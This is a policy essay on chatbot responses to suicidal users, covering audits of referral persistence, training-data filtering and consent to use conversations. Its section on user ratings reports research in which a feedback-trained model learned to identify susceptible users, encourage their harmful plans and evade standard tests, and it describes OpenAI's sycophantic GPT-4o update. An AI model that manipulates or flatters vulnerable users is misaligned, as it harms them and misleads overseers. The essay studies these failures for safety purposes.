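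Clinicians have a legal duty of care, often know the patient's history, and can telephone the next day. Chatbots have no equivalent, and few can even make a warm handoff to a crisis worker. The policy should stop the model from implying that it offers these things. The reply instructions in *Risk and Refusal* (2026), for instance, forbid it to claim that it has alerted anyone or to promise confidentiality. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's chat log, recommends more explicit reminders. In an interview with the psychiatrist Allen Frances, *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025), she says a chatbot should repeat every time that it is a machine and that human connection matters. If a user asks it to act as their therapist, she says it should decline and help them work out whom they could talk to. Reminding people that they are talking to a machine need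 not put them off, since participants in the virtual-interviewer experiment were less afraid to disclose things when they believed no human was involved.

### Three designs

The simplest design is a fixed refusal that gives a crisis number and nothing more. The provider can have clinicians check the message and translators translate it accurately, and it does not get worse over a long conversation. But someone who sometimes wishes they were dead gets the same message as someone who intends to die tonight, and it offers nothing to a person who has already declined the number.

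In the second design, the chatbot refers the user to other help and keeps supporting them. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that ChatGPT can give people a supportive space and guide them towards friends, family or a professional when appropriate. Anthropic says Claude should respond with empathy and be honest about its limitations as an AI. Keeping the user talking gives the chatbot a chance to ask questions and detect signs that things are getting worse. However, the chatbot then has to get every later reply right, not only the first. A conversation that goes well can also lead the user not to tell anyone else.

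A graded policy changes the reply according to severity. At the standard level in *Risk and Refusal*, the model gives practical help and does not raise suicide unless the message calls for it. At the elevated level, it responds to what the person has said, asks about their safety, mentions 988 and emergency services, and encourages contact with a trusted person or professional. It may add one short coping exercise. Whiteside would also direct people more firmly towards others as their distress rises. Her chatbot would offer to help someone about to act get through the next ten minutes and to connect them with 988.

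Grading replies by risk spares people referrals they don't need and leaves room for a stronger response to those in most danger. But it depends on judging risk, which people do badly and chatbots have also done badly. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, describe a study in which older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini rated cases involving military veterans. The chatbots rated the most acute cases lower than clinicians did, and the least acute cases higher. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, which avoids missing emergencies but also sends people who may not need it.

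Underrating a person's risk is more dangerous than overrating it if a low rating removes help. A sensible graded policy would therefore require the chatbot to ask about safety and give a crisis line number after any disclosure of suicidal thoughts, whatever the rating. A higher rating would only add to this minimum. Someone wrongly placed at the lowest level would get a gentler reply than they needed, but would still be asked about their safety and given the number.

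### What tests of 2025 models found

Ryan McBain of RAND and colleagues tested whether chatbots adjusted their answers to the level of risk. Clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide on a five-step scale by how likely someone was to use the answer to attempt suicide. The researchers put each question 100 times to ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini), Claude (3.5 Sonnet) and Gemini (1.5 Pro), collecting 9,000 replies. Elbarbary and colleagues report that all three declined to answer the very-high-risk questions, and that ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones.

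Between those extremes, the clinicians' ratings made little difference. ChatGPT answered 78% of the time at the high-risk level and 73% at the low-risk level, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025). ChatGPT and Claude also answered some questions about how lethal particular methods are. Gemini erred in the other direction and did not answer when asked which US state has the highest suicide rate. The study is good evidence about rules on information but weaker evidence about replies to a person in crisis, because the questions came one at a time and the chatbots had no information about who was asking.

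Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs*, looked at the reply itself. (Other papers cite an earlier version as Santos and colleagues.) Therapists wrote messages that would oblige a clinician to stop and assess the danger, covering suicide, domestic abuse and psychosis among other emergencies. Three experts then checked each reply for five behaviours:

- naming the specific danger
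- expressing empathy
- encouraging the person to seek help
- giving a specific resource, such as a helpline number
- inviting the person to say more about the danger

Claude 3.7 had the best average, at 0.88 out of 1. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, showed empathy and encouraged help-seeking every time but never invited the user to continue, and its average was below 0.5. Grok often invited the user to continue but never gave a specific resource. The ranking is uncertain. The researchers say they judged 30 replies per model, but their scores for single behaviours are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each may rest on only six messages. The list of behaviours is more useful than the scores, because a policy author can use it as a checklist.

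Judd and colleagues applied the same checklist to longer conversations in their study of five fictional clients, in which the chatbot pulled back as disclosures mounted. In the study, 43 therapists and trainees played the clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and marked 829 replies. Only 14% of replies invited the client to continue. When a client disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 5% if the disclosure came in the first message and 0.8% if it came in the seventh.

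Each message added one risk factor, so the number of risk factors rose with the length of the conversation. The study therefore can't show whether the model withdrew because the client seemed to be in more danger or because the conversation had gone on longer. Seven-message conversations about something harmless would have helped to separate the two explanations. The model also became more likely to acknowledge the risk as the conversation went on, but it rarely asked the client to say more.

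These results come from models that their makers have mostly replaced, and several of the faults have become less common. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) tested five somewhat newer models on 2,046 messages that suggested a crisis. GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 rarely gave harmful replies, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast did so much more often. All five relied on formulaic replies and handled indirect signs of danger poorly. By September 2026, almost every chatbot gave a specific resource at the first disclosure.

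### After the user says no

Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots from eight companies that month. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each chatbot. In each, a simulated user began by expressing a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The user then asked to change the subject and sent ten messages about medieval history.

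The chatbots recommended outside help in 99.7% of first replies, and virtually all of those recommendations named a specific resource. About 73% of first replies also asked about the user's safety. California has required companion chatbots to make referrals to outside help since January 2026, but checking only first replies for referrals can't distinguish a good policy from a poor one, because nearly all of these replies include one.

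After the first refusal, the chatbots differed widely from one another. Persistence, the number of refusals after which a chatbot was still recommending outside help, averaged 9.94 out of 10 for Gemini 3.7 Flash but only 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5. Nearly half of the chatbots (eight) dropped the recommendation after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27% of all conversations, the chatbot was still recommending it after the tenth refusal.

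Real people often refuse too. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people who saw crisis-line information while searching online about suicide went on to call. They also cite research that found people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help.

Persistence alone is a poor measure of quality, however. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always kept recommending help, but it asked about safety in only 2% of its replies after a refusal and offered to keep talking in fewer than 1%. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always dropped the referral at once, yet it asked about safety in every one of those replies. The measure also stops counting at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that leaves the referral out of one message scores the same as one that never mentions help again. Opus 5.5 returned to the referral after the change of subject in 76% of conversations,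 compared with 1.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The researchers tested two versions of each of five chatbots, and in all five the newer version persisted less. Persistence fell most in OpenAI's models, where the average dropped by about half in both pairs. The Claude models started near zero and could hardly fall further. The newer versions did improve in some other ways. In four of the five pairs, the newer version asked about safety slightly more often after a refusal, and in two it was more likely to bring up outside help again after the change of subject. Still, a provider can't assume that an update preserves what the old model did.

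Severity affected the chatbots' persistence less than a clinician would want. The chatbots kept recommending help through an average of 4.27 refusals when users stated an intention to act, and 3.01 when users wished to be dead. Severity made a bigger difference after the change of subject, when the chatbots returned to the referral in 68% of conversations that began with intent and 40% of those that began with a passive wish.

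In the audit, chatbots rarely attempted persuasion, the middle step of QPR. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help after a refusal, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping them. The most persistent chatbots produced a large share of those replies and so weigh heavily in the total, but even GLM 5.3, which had the highest rate, asked about barriers in only 12% of its replies after a refusal.

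Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. When one user declined help, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about safety, but a QPR trainer would worry that it had replaced the people it was meant to refer the user to. This finding is less certain than the persistence scores. A language model coded the replies for this framing. In a check on 200 replies, it found the framing in 35%, while Claude Opus 5, coding the replies it could handle, found it in only 14.5%.

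The simulated user was also more stubborn than most people, never softening or giving a full explanation. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how many times a chatbot should repeat a referral.

### Published rules and actual replies

The table below compares each company's public rules with what one of its recent models did after a refusal. The rules come from Saltz and Leibowicz's February 2026 comparison, with later additions from OpenAI and Anthropic. The rules listed for Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek date from February and may have changed since.

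| Company | Published approach | Model in the audit by Nepal and colleagues | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Offered to keep talking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Refer to a crisis line and offer support; take earlier warning signs into account | GPT-6 Sol | 83% | 97% | 98% |
| Anthropic | Respond with empathy and honesty about being an AI; show a crisis banner when a classifier detects risk | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3% | 100% | 100% |
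| Google | Redirect to crisis resources without continuing the conversation | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.6% | 5% | 1% |
| xAI | Ban on promoting or facilitating harm to human life, including the user's own | Grok 4.7 | 97% | 11% | 26% |
| DeepSeek | No public rule on self-harm found | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19% | 84% | 97% |
| Meta | Tools that let outside developers block replies that enable or encourage self-harm | Not tested | – | – | – |

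OpenAI has published the most detail. It trains ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to 988, the Samaritans or, in other countries, an international directory of helplines. In 2026, OpenAI added that it had trained ChatGPT to respond to earlier signs of danger by calming the situation, withholding details or suggesting something safer. For teenagers at imminent risk, OpenAI wants the model to urge contact with emergency services or crisis resources. These statements describe the company's intentions, and none specifies what ChatGPT should do after a user refuses outside help. ChatGPT's default model in September urged outside help in 43% of its replies after a refusal, about half the rate of GPT-6 Sol.

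Anthropic has also published a suicide and self-harm protocol. When Anthropic learns that a user is in danger through something other than its automated detection, such as a report from another person, it assesses how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is. The protocol states that Claude is not a substitute for professional mental health care, yet Claude often stops recommending such care after one refusal.

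The figures for Google's Flash model closely match the company's stated approach. In the same audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved quite differently, urging outside help in 44% of its replies after a refusal and offering to keep talking in 83%. Evidently, a company's published rule doesn't reliably predict how each of its models will behave.

These comparisons may not hold for consumer apps, because Nepal and colleagues reached the models through a developer interface, without the system prompts and other safety features that an app may add. That may explain why Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates technology for families, seems to have reached the opposite verdict on Claude. Its testers found that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when they pushed back or tried to change the subject. They tested earlier models, in a product that let users call or text 988 from the chat.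 "Holding firm" may also include continuing to ask about safety, which the Claude models in the audit did in more than 90% of their replies after a refusal.

### One conversation, three replies

Suppose an adult writes that they sometimes think they would be better off dead. The chatbot says it is sorry they feel this way, asks whether they are thinking of killing themselves, and gives them the number of the 988 crisis line. The user answers that the thoughts come and go, that they have no plan, and that they don't want to call anyone. Then they ask for help with a job application.

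Under a fixed refusal, the chatbot might reply, "I can't help with that right now. Please call or text 988." This makes clear that the danger matters, and if the user is hiding a plan, it puts the number in front of them again. But they have just turned the number down, and the message gives them no reason to reconsider. They have also learned that the chatbot stops helping with everything else when they mention suicide, so next time they may not mention it. Applying for a job may even be a good sign, since Saltz and Leibowicz list goals for the future among the protective factors.

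The chatbot could instead follow the user's lead and reply, "Of course. What's the job, and what do they want to know about you?" This respects an adult's decision and keeps the conversation going, and an hour spent on an application may do them some good. But the chatbot has only the user's word that there is no plan, and people change the subject both when they feel better and when they regret having said so much. Nobody else knows what the user said, so nobody else will raise it again if the chatbot doesn't.

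A reply closer to QPR would do both: "Yes, let's work on it. Can I ask one thing first? What puts you off contacting 988? You can text if you'd rather not talk, or we could think about someone you know." This reply is probably the best of the three for this user, though no trial has tested it and some people will find even one more question intrusive. The chatbot also has to be able to deal with the answer. If the user is afraid that someone will send the police, the chatbot needs accurate information about when that happens, because a false reassurance would be worse than not asking.

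The policy also has to say what happens if the user ignores the question. The chatbot could help with the application and ask once more at the end, or sooner if a new sign of danger appears. *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, lists users who don't want a handoff and prefer talking to AI among the field's open problems, so any number the policy sets for repeat questions is a guess for now.

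None of this would be right if the user had said they meant to die that night. In that case, the application should wait, and the chatbot should keep asking whether they are safe, encourage them to move away from anything they could use to hurt themselves, and urge them to contact 988, emergency services or someone who can be with them, however often they decline.

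## Choosing and screening training data

A written policy has little effect until the model has learned to follow it. The system prompt can repeat the rules in every conversation, but how a chatbot responds to someone in despair depends largely on its training. The developer must choose the sources of the training text, decide what to filter out, add examples of good crisis replies, and decide whether to train the model on users' ratings.

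### Sources

Much of the training text comes from the web. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, and C4 and FineWeb are cleaned-up collections drawn from it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort a million pages from each. They separated pages that promote a harm from pages that discuss it, so that a pro-suicide forum and a prevention charity would get different labels.

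| Collection | Pages promoting self-inflicted harm | Pages discussing it without promoting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| C4 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| FineWeb | 1.6% | 1.3% |

The category includes extreme dieting and drug misuse, so the shares for suicide and self-injury alone must be smaller. FineWeb has a larger share of harmful pages than the raw archive, probably because its quality filters remove many shopping sites, so health pages and personal writing make up more of what remains. A developer who picks a collection because it is generally clean may end up with more text about self-harm.

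Before running any classifier, a developer can leave out forums known for promoting suicide and include clinical guidelines, charities' advice and stories of recovery. Few developers seem to do much more than this. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most use simple rules that remove a small amount of text, such as pages from particular addresses or pages with explicit profanity. Such rules can miss a post that encourages suicide but contains no profanity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model, lists filters for sexual content and personal data but leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work.

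### What a filter removes

To build a filter for harmful text, a developer first needs a definition of harm and some labelled examples. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a GPT-4 model score 10,000 texts from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and trained a small classifier to imitate the scores. They then ran the classifier and a second model over a much larger collection and kept the higher of the two scores for each text. Finally, the developer picks a cut-off and decides what to do with the texts that score above it.

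Filters of this kind easily misclassify helpful text as harmful. On the scale Maini and colleagues used, a brief mention of self-harm without detail scores 3, so a charity's advice page could score almost as high as a page that encourages self-harm, which scores 4. They also counted harmful phrases in their data, and their list for suicide and self-harm includes "suicide hotline". One model they tried as a scorer gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing a "suggestion of self-harm".

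Recall and precision measure how well a filter works. Recall is the share of harmful text that the filter catches. Precision, which clinicians call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged text that is harmful.

Suppose a developer has one trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training data, and 0.05% of them, or 500 million, come from text that encourages self-harm. A filter with 90% recall removes 450 million of these and leaves 50 million. If its precision is 50%, it also removes 450 million harmless tokens, some of them from prevention material. In total, the filter removes 0.09% of the collection, which would hardly affect the model's general ability.

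This filter wrongly removes only about one harmless token in 2,200, but its precision is just 50% because harmful text is so rare. Its mistakes, however, fall mainly on text that resembles the target, such as prevention leaflets and survivors' accounts. Suppose the collection held a billion tokens of such writing and the filter removed 300 million. The model would lose 30% of its best material on how to talk about suicide, but the ratio of prevention to encouragement would still rise from 2:1 to 14:1. On these numbers the filter is worth running, and the developer could recover much of the loss by exempting text from health services and charities.

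Real filters for self-harm may perform much like this example. On a test set of 491 pages, the GPT-4o prompt that Mendu and colleagues wrote had a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.59 for pages promoting self-inflicted harm. There were only 12 such pages, so it found 10 of them and wrongly flagged about 7 others, and a few more pages could change either figure a lot. The team also trained a smaller, cheaper classifier, which scored 0.88 on both measures. But the labels for that test came from the GPT-4o prompt, so the scores measure how closely the classifier reproduces the prompt's labels, including its mistakes.

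People who check filters by hand often disagree with them. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) had two annotators review 500 sentences, and they would have kept 88.5% of those that pretraining filters had flagged. The researchers chose many sentences on which automated systems gave conflicting results, so this figure overstates the error rate on ordinary text. The study covered mentions of gender and origin, not self-harm, but one finding is relevant here. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a widely used list of sexual words caught 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. Saltz and Leibowicz name transgender youth as a group at elevated risk of suicide. A model trained on less text about their lives may well be worse at talking to them.

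### Whether filtering makes a model safer

Removing harmful text from training data can make a model less safe. Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on different versions of the same web text. They fine-tuned each model to refuse harmful requests, trained it a little further on maths problems, and then measured how often it complied with harmful requests. The model trained on unfiltered text complied 38.8% of the time, while the one trained only on the safest text complied 43.8% of the time. The researchers think the second model did worse because it had never seen harmful text and so hadn't learned how to respond to it.

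Adding material gave better results. Rewriting moderately harmful text as lessons that explained the danger lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request brought it to 25.1%, and adding short articles on why such requests are wrong brought it to 20.0%.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to training data. They trained billion-parameter models on C4 plus varying amounts of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The model trained on 10% 4chan posts was more toxic at first, scoring 50 out of 100 on one test against 41 for a model trained on C4 alone. But after the researchers trained both to prefer better replies over worse ones, it scored 27 and the C4-only model 39. They explain that training on plenty of toxic text leads a model to represent toxicity more distinctly, which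 makes it easier to suppress. The advantage almost vanished (38 against 39) when they used ordinary fine-tuning on example replies instead.

It's doubtful how far this carries over to self-harm, because the researchers measured toxicity with software that detects abusive language, and a post that encourages suicide can be tender. A model trained on a lot of 4chan may learn to recognise cruelty but still miss kindly worded posts that agree life is hopeless.

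Filtering training data seems to work better for keeping knowledge out of a model than for preventing harmful behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text related to biological threats still lacked that knowledge after attempts to tamper with them, but that filtering did not protect as durably against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. If self-harm follows the same pattern, a filter should do more to keep a model from learning about methods than to stop it from encouraging suicide. However, information about methods is scattered through medicine, news and fiction, so removing it thoroughly would also remove a lot of useful text. A model that had never read about a method might also fail to notice when a user hinted at it.

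None of these teams set out to test text about suicide or self-harm, and perhaps no published experiment has. Mendu and colleagues came closest, but they left training a model on their filtered data to future work. For now, the sensible course is probably to remove instructions and outright encouragement, keep discussion, and put more effort into what the developer adds.

A developer also cannot assume that the benefits of filtering will last. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes image generators that still produced unsafe pictures after training only on images judged safe, apparently by combining harmless elements. Further training on safe images alone made the problem worse. Chatbots may behave differently, and the models that Maini and colleagues trained on both filtered and added text remained fairly safe after the maths training. But a small service that adapts a large developer's model should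 retest it afterwards.

### Examples of good replies

A pretrained model continues text and has not yet learned to answer a person. Mendu and colleagues gave six such models the openings of passages from web pages, cut where a harmful continuation was likely. In the self-inflicted harm category, the models produced harmful continuations for about 15% of the openings that were not harmful, the highest rate of the five categories. Fine-tuning has to replace this behavior with better responses, so the developer needs examples of conversations with people in crisis.

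Peart and colleagues report that in OpenAI's own tests, compliance with its rules on delusions, psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 93% after the company worked with clinicians. Those figures don't separate the effect of the clinicians' examples from the effect of anything else the company changed.

Clinicians can write training conversations themselves, including both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. For a user who says their family would be better off without them, a clinician might write one reply that asks directly about suicide and another that only offers sympathy, and mark the first as better. The replies should be sound, and the conversations won't expose anyone's private information if the clinician doesn't draw on a real patient. The users' messages are likely to be less convincing, because people type differently at two in the morning from how they talk in a consulting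 room. Clinicians' time is also expensive, so there will be few examples, and they will reflect the views of whoever wrote them. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some prioritized safety and others engagement or cultural context. A company whose clinicians all share one of these priorities will train it into its model, perhaps without knowing it.

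Synthetic conversations written by another language model are cheap, and a developer can generate thousands of variations in age, dialect and severity. They expose nobody's private life unless the developer bases them on real chats. But they reflect the tendencies of the model that wrote them and the instructions it received. When Maini and colleagues first asked a model to rewrite sensitive text, it often removed important details. They got better results by asking it to write for middle-school pupils, but that tone would grate on a suicidal adult. Their refusal dialogues are also a poor pattern for crisis replies. Politely declining and suggesting an alternative is the right response to a request for help with fraud, but it would turn away someone who had just said they wanted to die.

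Synthetic users may also be too typical. A model asked for a depressed person will probably produce someone sad and tearful, but Peart and colleagues cite a US survey in which men reported more anger attacks, substance misuse and risk-taking than women. When researchers counted such symptoms alongside the standard ones, about as many men as women met the criteria for depression (33.3% and 30.6%). A developer can correct for this only if they know which symptoms to ask for.

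Real conversations include typing errors, jokes and requests for a recipe between two disclosures, which the other two lack. They also include the chatbot's original replies, and clinicians would have to rewrite the bad ones before a model was trained on them. Users who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who don't, and the people most afraid of exposure are likely to be missing. Privacy is the biggest problem, because models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing duplicate text to reduce that risk and scrubbing personal details, but a story about a particular illness, job and divorce can identify someone without naming them, even if they gave permission to use it.

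As a reasonable compromise, clinicians could write a core set of examples, a model could vary the users' messages, and clinicians could check a sample of the results. Developers could then test whether the invented users sound like real ones by comparing them with a small set of real conversations kept out of the training data. Peart and colleagues describe a study that used a different mixture for testing. It inserted statements checked by clinicians, some with suicidal ideation and some without, into real therapy transcripts.

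### User ratings

Most chatbots let users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are free to the company and plentiful, which makes them tempting training data. Training on them makes the chatbot more likely to give replies like those users approved and less likely to give replies like those they rejected.

User approval is a poor measure of whether a reply helped. Suppose a user who hasn't slept for two nights says they are quitting their job to invest their savings. One reply congratulates them and another asks about their sleep. If 80% of such users would approve of the first and 30% of the second, training on approval will favour congratulating them. Users rate the reply within seconds, so the rating doesn't reflect what later happens to their savings. Training on millions of such ratings teaches a model to be sycophantic.

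Current models agree with people a great deal. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 11 models by Cheng and colleagues, which found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This difference is relative, so if people had affirmed 40 of 100 actions, the models would have affirmed about 60. The finding can't show that users' ratings are the cause, because models also learn flattery from ordinary text, and paid raters like agreement too.

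The most relevant causal evidence comes from an experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already safety-trained by its maker, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, these users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use, theft or violence, and approved of replies that supported it. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging such behavior.

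The researchers then made only some of the users susceptible, meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from the background information it received about each user. It encouraged their harmful plans and kept giving everyone else appropriate advice. Nobody had instructed it to treat the two groups differently, but doing so earned the most approval.

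A provider could easily miss such a model. When 2% of users were susceptible, it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples did not help much, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using a second model to screen out harmful conversations before training often reduced the problem, but in a setting where a chatbot booked tickets, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying about failed bookings.

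These results come from simulated users, whose reactions the researchers designed, and from models that are now old and small (the largest they tried had 27 billion parameters). They show that a model can get a high average rating while seriously harming a small minority of users, such as vulnerable people, but they don't show that any commercial chatbot singles out susceptible people.

OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update days later because it flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as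 saying the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that before release, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, and their liking it persuaded the company to go ahead. User approval was bound to be a weak check on a model that OpenAI had just trained to win approval.

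In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when users come to regret a reply, but it helps less when someone grows dependent on a chatbot and stays satisfied throughout.

User ratings are still useful for finding wrong answers and clumsy writing. The safest rule would be to exclude them from training for any conversation that touches on suicide, self-harm, psychosis, mania or abuse, and to use clinicians' ratings instead. Some of these conversations are easy to miss, such as those with a cheerful user in a manic state, so providers should also compare how a newly trained model responds to different kinds of simulated user, including a few who reward bad advice.

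### China's rules on training data

China has written some of these steps into law. Its measures on human-like interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, cover chatbots that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. They exclude work assistants and services that only answer factual questions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the duties in Article 11, which apply to both pretraining and later training. (In the December 2025 draft, as Zhao and Sima's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) shows, similar duties were in Article 10.) Providers must:

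- obtain training data lawfully, and ensure that it complies with the law and with "socialist core values"
- clean and label the data, and guard against tampering
- make the data more diverse, and improve the safety of content through methods such as negative sampling
- assess the safety and reliability of any synthetic data
- inspect the data routinely and keep improving it
- protect the data against leaks

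Negative sampling means training a model on bad examples marked as bad, so that it learns to avoid them. The article names this method, which leaves room for keeping some harmful text to use in this way. That fits the results of Maini and colleagues better than a simple duty to delete would. The requirement to assess synthetic data is also sensible, but the test of socialist core values has more to do with politics than with safety. The summary also gives no standard for how much harmful text a filter must catch or how much prevention material it may lose.

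Article 11, as Latham & Watkins summarise it, doesn't mention user ratings, but Article 8 bans "excessively catering to users" and inducing emotional dependency. A provider may therefore train on thumbs-up ratings as long as the resulting chatbot doesn't flatter people too much, and the provider has to work out for itself how to judge that.

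## Asking consent to use conversations

Most companies that run consumer chatbots train their models on users' conversations until the user objects, which is opt-out consent. Under opt-in consent, a company uses nothing until the user agrees. The difference matters more to someone disclosing sensitive information than to someone asking how to cook pasta. A person who describes a suicide attempt may be telling the chatbot something they have told nobody else, and will usually also describe what led to it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman et al., 2025) gives the example of a chat that reveals both that someone has HIV and that they got it from injecting drugs.

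### What makes consent valid

Consent is valid only if the person knows what they are agreeing to, is free to refuse, agrees to a specific use, can weigh the decision, and can withdraw as easily as they agreed. Companies struggle to meet these conditions with any user, and a user's distress, youth or dependence makes them harder to meet.

The first difficulty is informing users. King and colleagues read 28 documents from six American developers to work out what happens to people's chats, and OpenAI alone had spread this information across at least six of them. Few people in good health would read six documents, let alone someone who hasn't slept for two nights. The most important facts fit in one sentence: the company may train on this conversation, and people working for it may read it. The second fact would surprise many users. King and colleagues cite reporting that contractors reviewing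 chats for Meta routinely saw details that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person themselves.

Users must also be able to refuse without losing much. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, turning off the setting that permits training also keeps future chats out of the user's history and disconnects some apps. This is a nuisance for most people, but if a companion chatbot worked the same way, a user who relied on it for company might agree to almost any use of their conversations to preserve its memory of them. A provider can remove this pressure by leaving everything else unchanged when a user refuses.

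Most people with a mental illness can make their own decisions, so a provider shouldn't assume that distress removes the capacity to consent. Timing is a harder problem. Suppose someone planning a holiday in January agrees to let the provider train on their conversations, then describes a suicide plan in March. They could weigh the decision when they agreed, but they didn't know what they would later share. Asking again during the March conversation would put a consent form in front of someone who needs help and may be in no state to decide. It would be better to keep that conversation out of training and ask about it weeks later, if at all.

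For children, the law usually requires a parent's consent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, an online service that relies on consent needs a parent's agreement for users under 16, though countries may lower that age to 13. A parent can protect a child from a company's interests, but not when the child is writing about abuse by that parent. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that a parent may control the training setting on a linked teenager's account. Microsoft avoids the problem by not training its chatbot, Copilot, on chats from signed-in users under 18.

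Opting out never fully withdraws a user's conversations from training. OpenAI applies an opt-out only to new conversations. Microsoft also applies it to past ones, within 30 days, but this can't undo earlier training because nobody can readily remove one person's chats from a finished model. A company that asks for consent fairly would explain these limits before the user agrees.

### A separate answer for each purpose

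A user may be happy for a chatbot to read and answer a message, but appalled if the company used the same message to sell them something. A provider should therefore ask for consent to each use separately.

Using messages to run the service needs the least formal consent process, since nobody can get a reply without sending a message. Memory is less straightforward. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from earlier chats to personalise its replies when Memory is on, while Microsoft says Copilot does not remember sensitive data. Not keeping this information protects privacy, but it also means that a chatbot may have no record today of the plan someone described yesterday. OpenAI treats safety as a separate purpose. According to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*, turning off memory does not disable the features that carry limited safety information between chats in rare, high-risk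 situations.

Training mostly benefits future users, and research may benefit people who never use the product, so wanting a reply doesn't imply agreeing to either. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* separately describes the data the company collects from ordinary chats and from people who choose to join its studies. Microsoft, by contrast, says outside research organisations may review Copilot conversations to improve safety, for example by studying how people look for extremist content.

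Advertising is the hardest use to defend. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI to choose which posts and ads people see (Meta, 2025). *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Nusca, 2025) reports that users can't opt out. The change does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea (MacRumors, 2025). Meta says it does not use sensitive topics such as health to target ads, but it has to recognise those topics first. It may miss them when someone writes that they are drinking more and avoiding their friends without naming an illness.

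Warning other people also needs the user's separate consent, preferably before any crisis. Under China's measures, for instance, providers collect details such as an emergency contact when a user registers.

### Iruda and Koko

In December 2020 the South Korean company Scatter Lab released Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Scatter Lab also ran apps, including Science of Love, to which people uploaded their private KakaoTalk messages with a partner to get an analysis of the relationship. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the company had used about 9.4 billion of these messages, from some 600,000 app users, to develop Iruda. The company had not removed names, phone numbers or addresses from them. Iruda sounded like a real young woman because it chose its replies from about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties.

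Hundreds of thousands of people tried Iruda within weeks. Some received hateful remarks about minorities, and others saw what looked like strangers' names and addresses. Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot in January 2021, and in April the commission fined it 103.3 million won (about $93,000).

The apps' privacy terms mentioned developing new services, and Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement. The commission rejected this because people seeking relationship advice could not have expected those terms to cover Iruda. It also found that the company had collected data on about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent.

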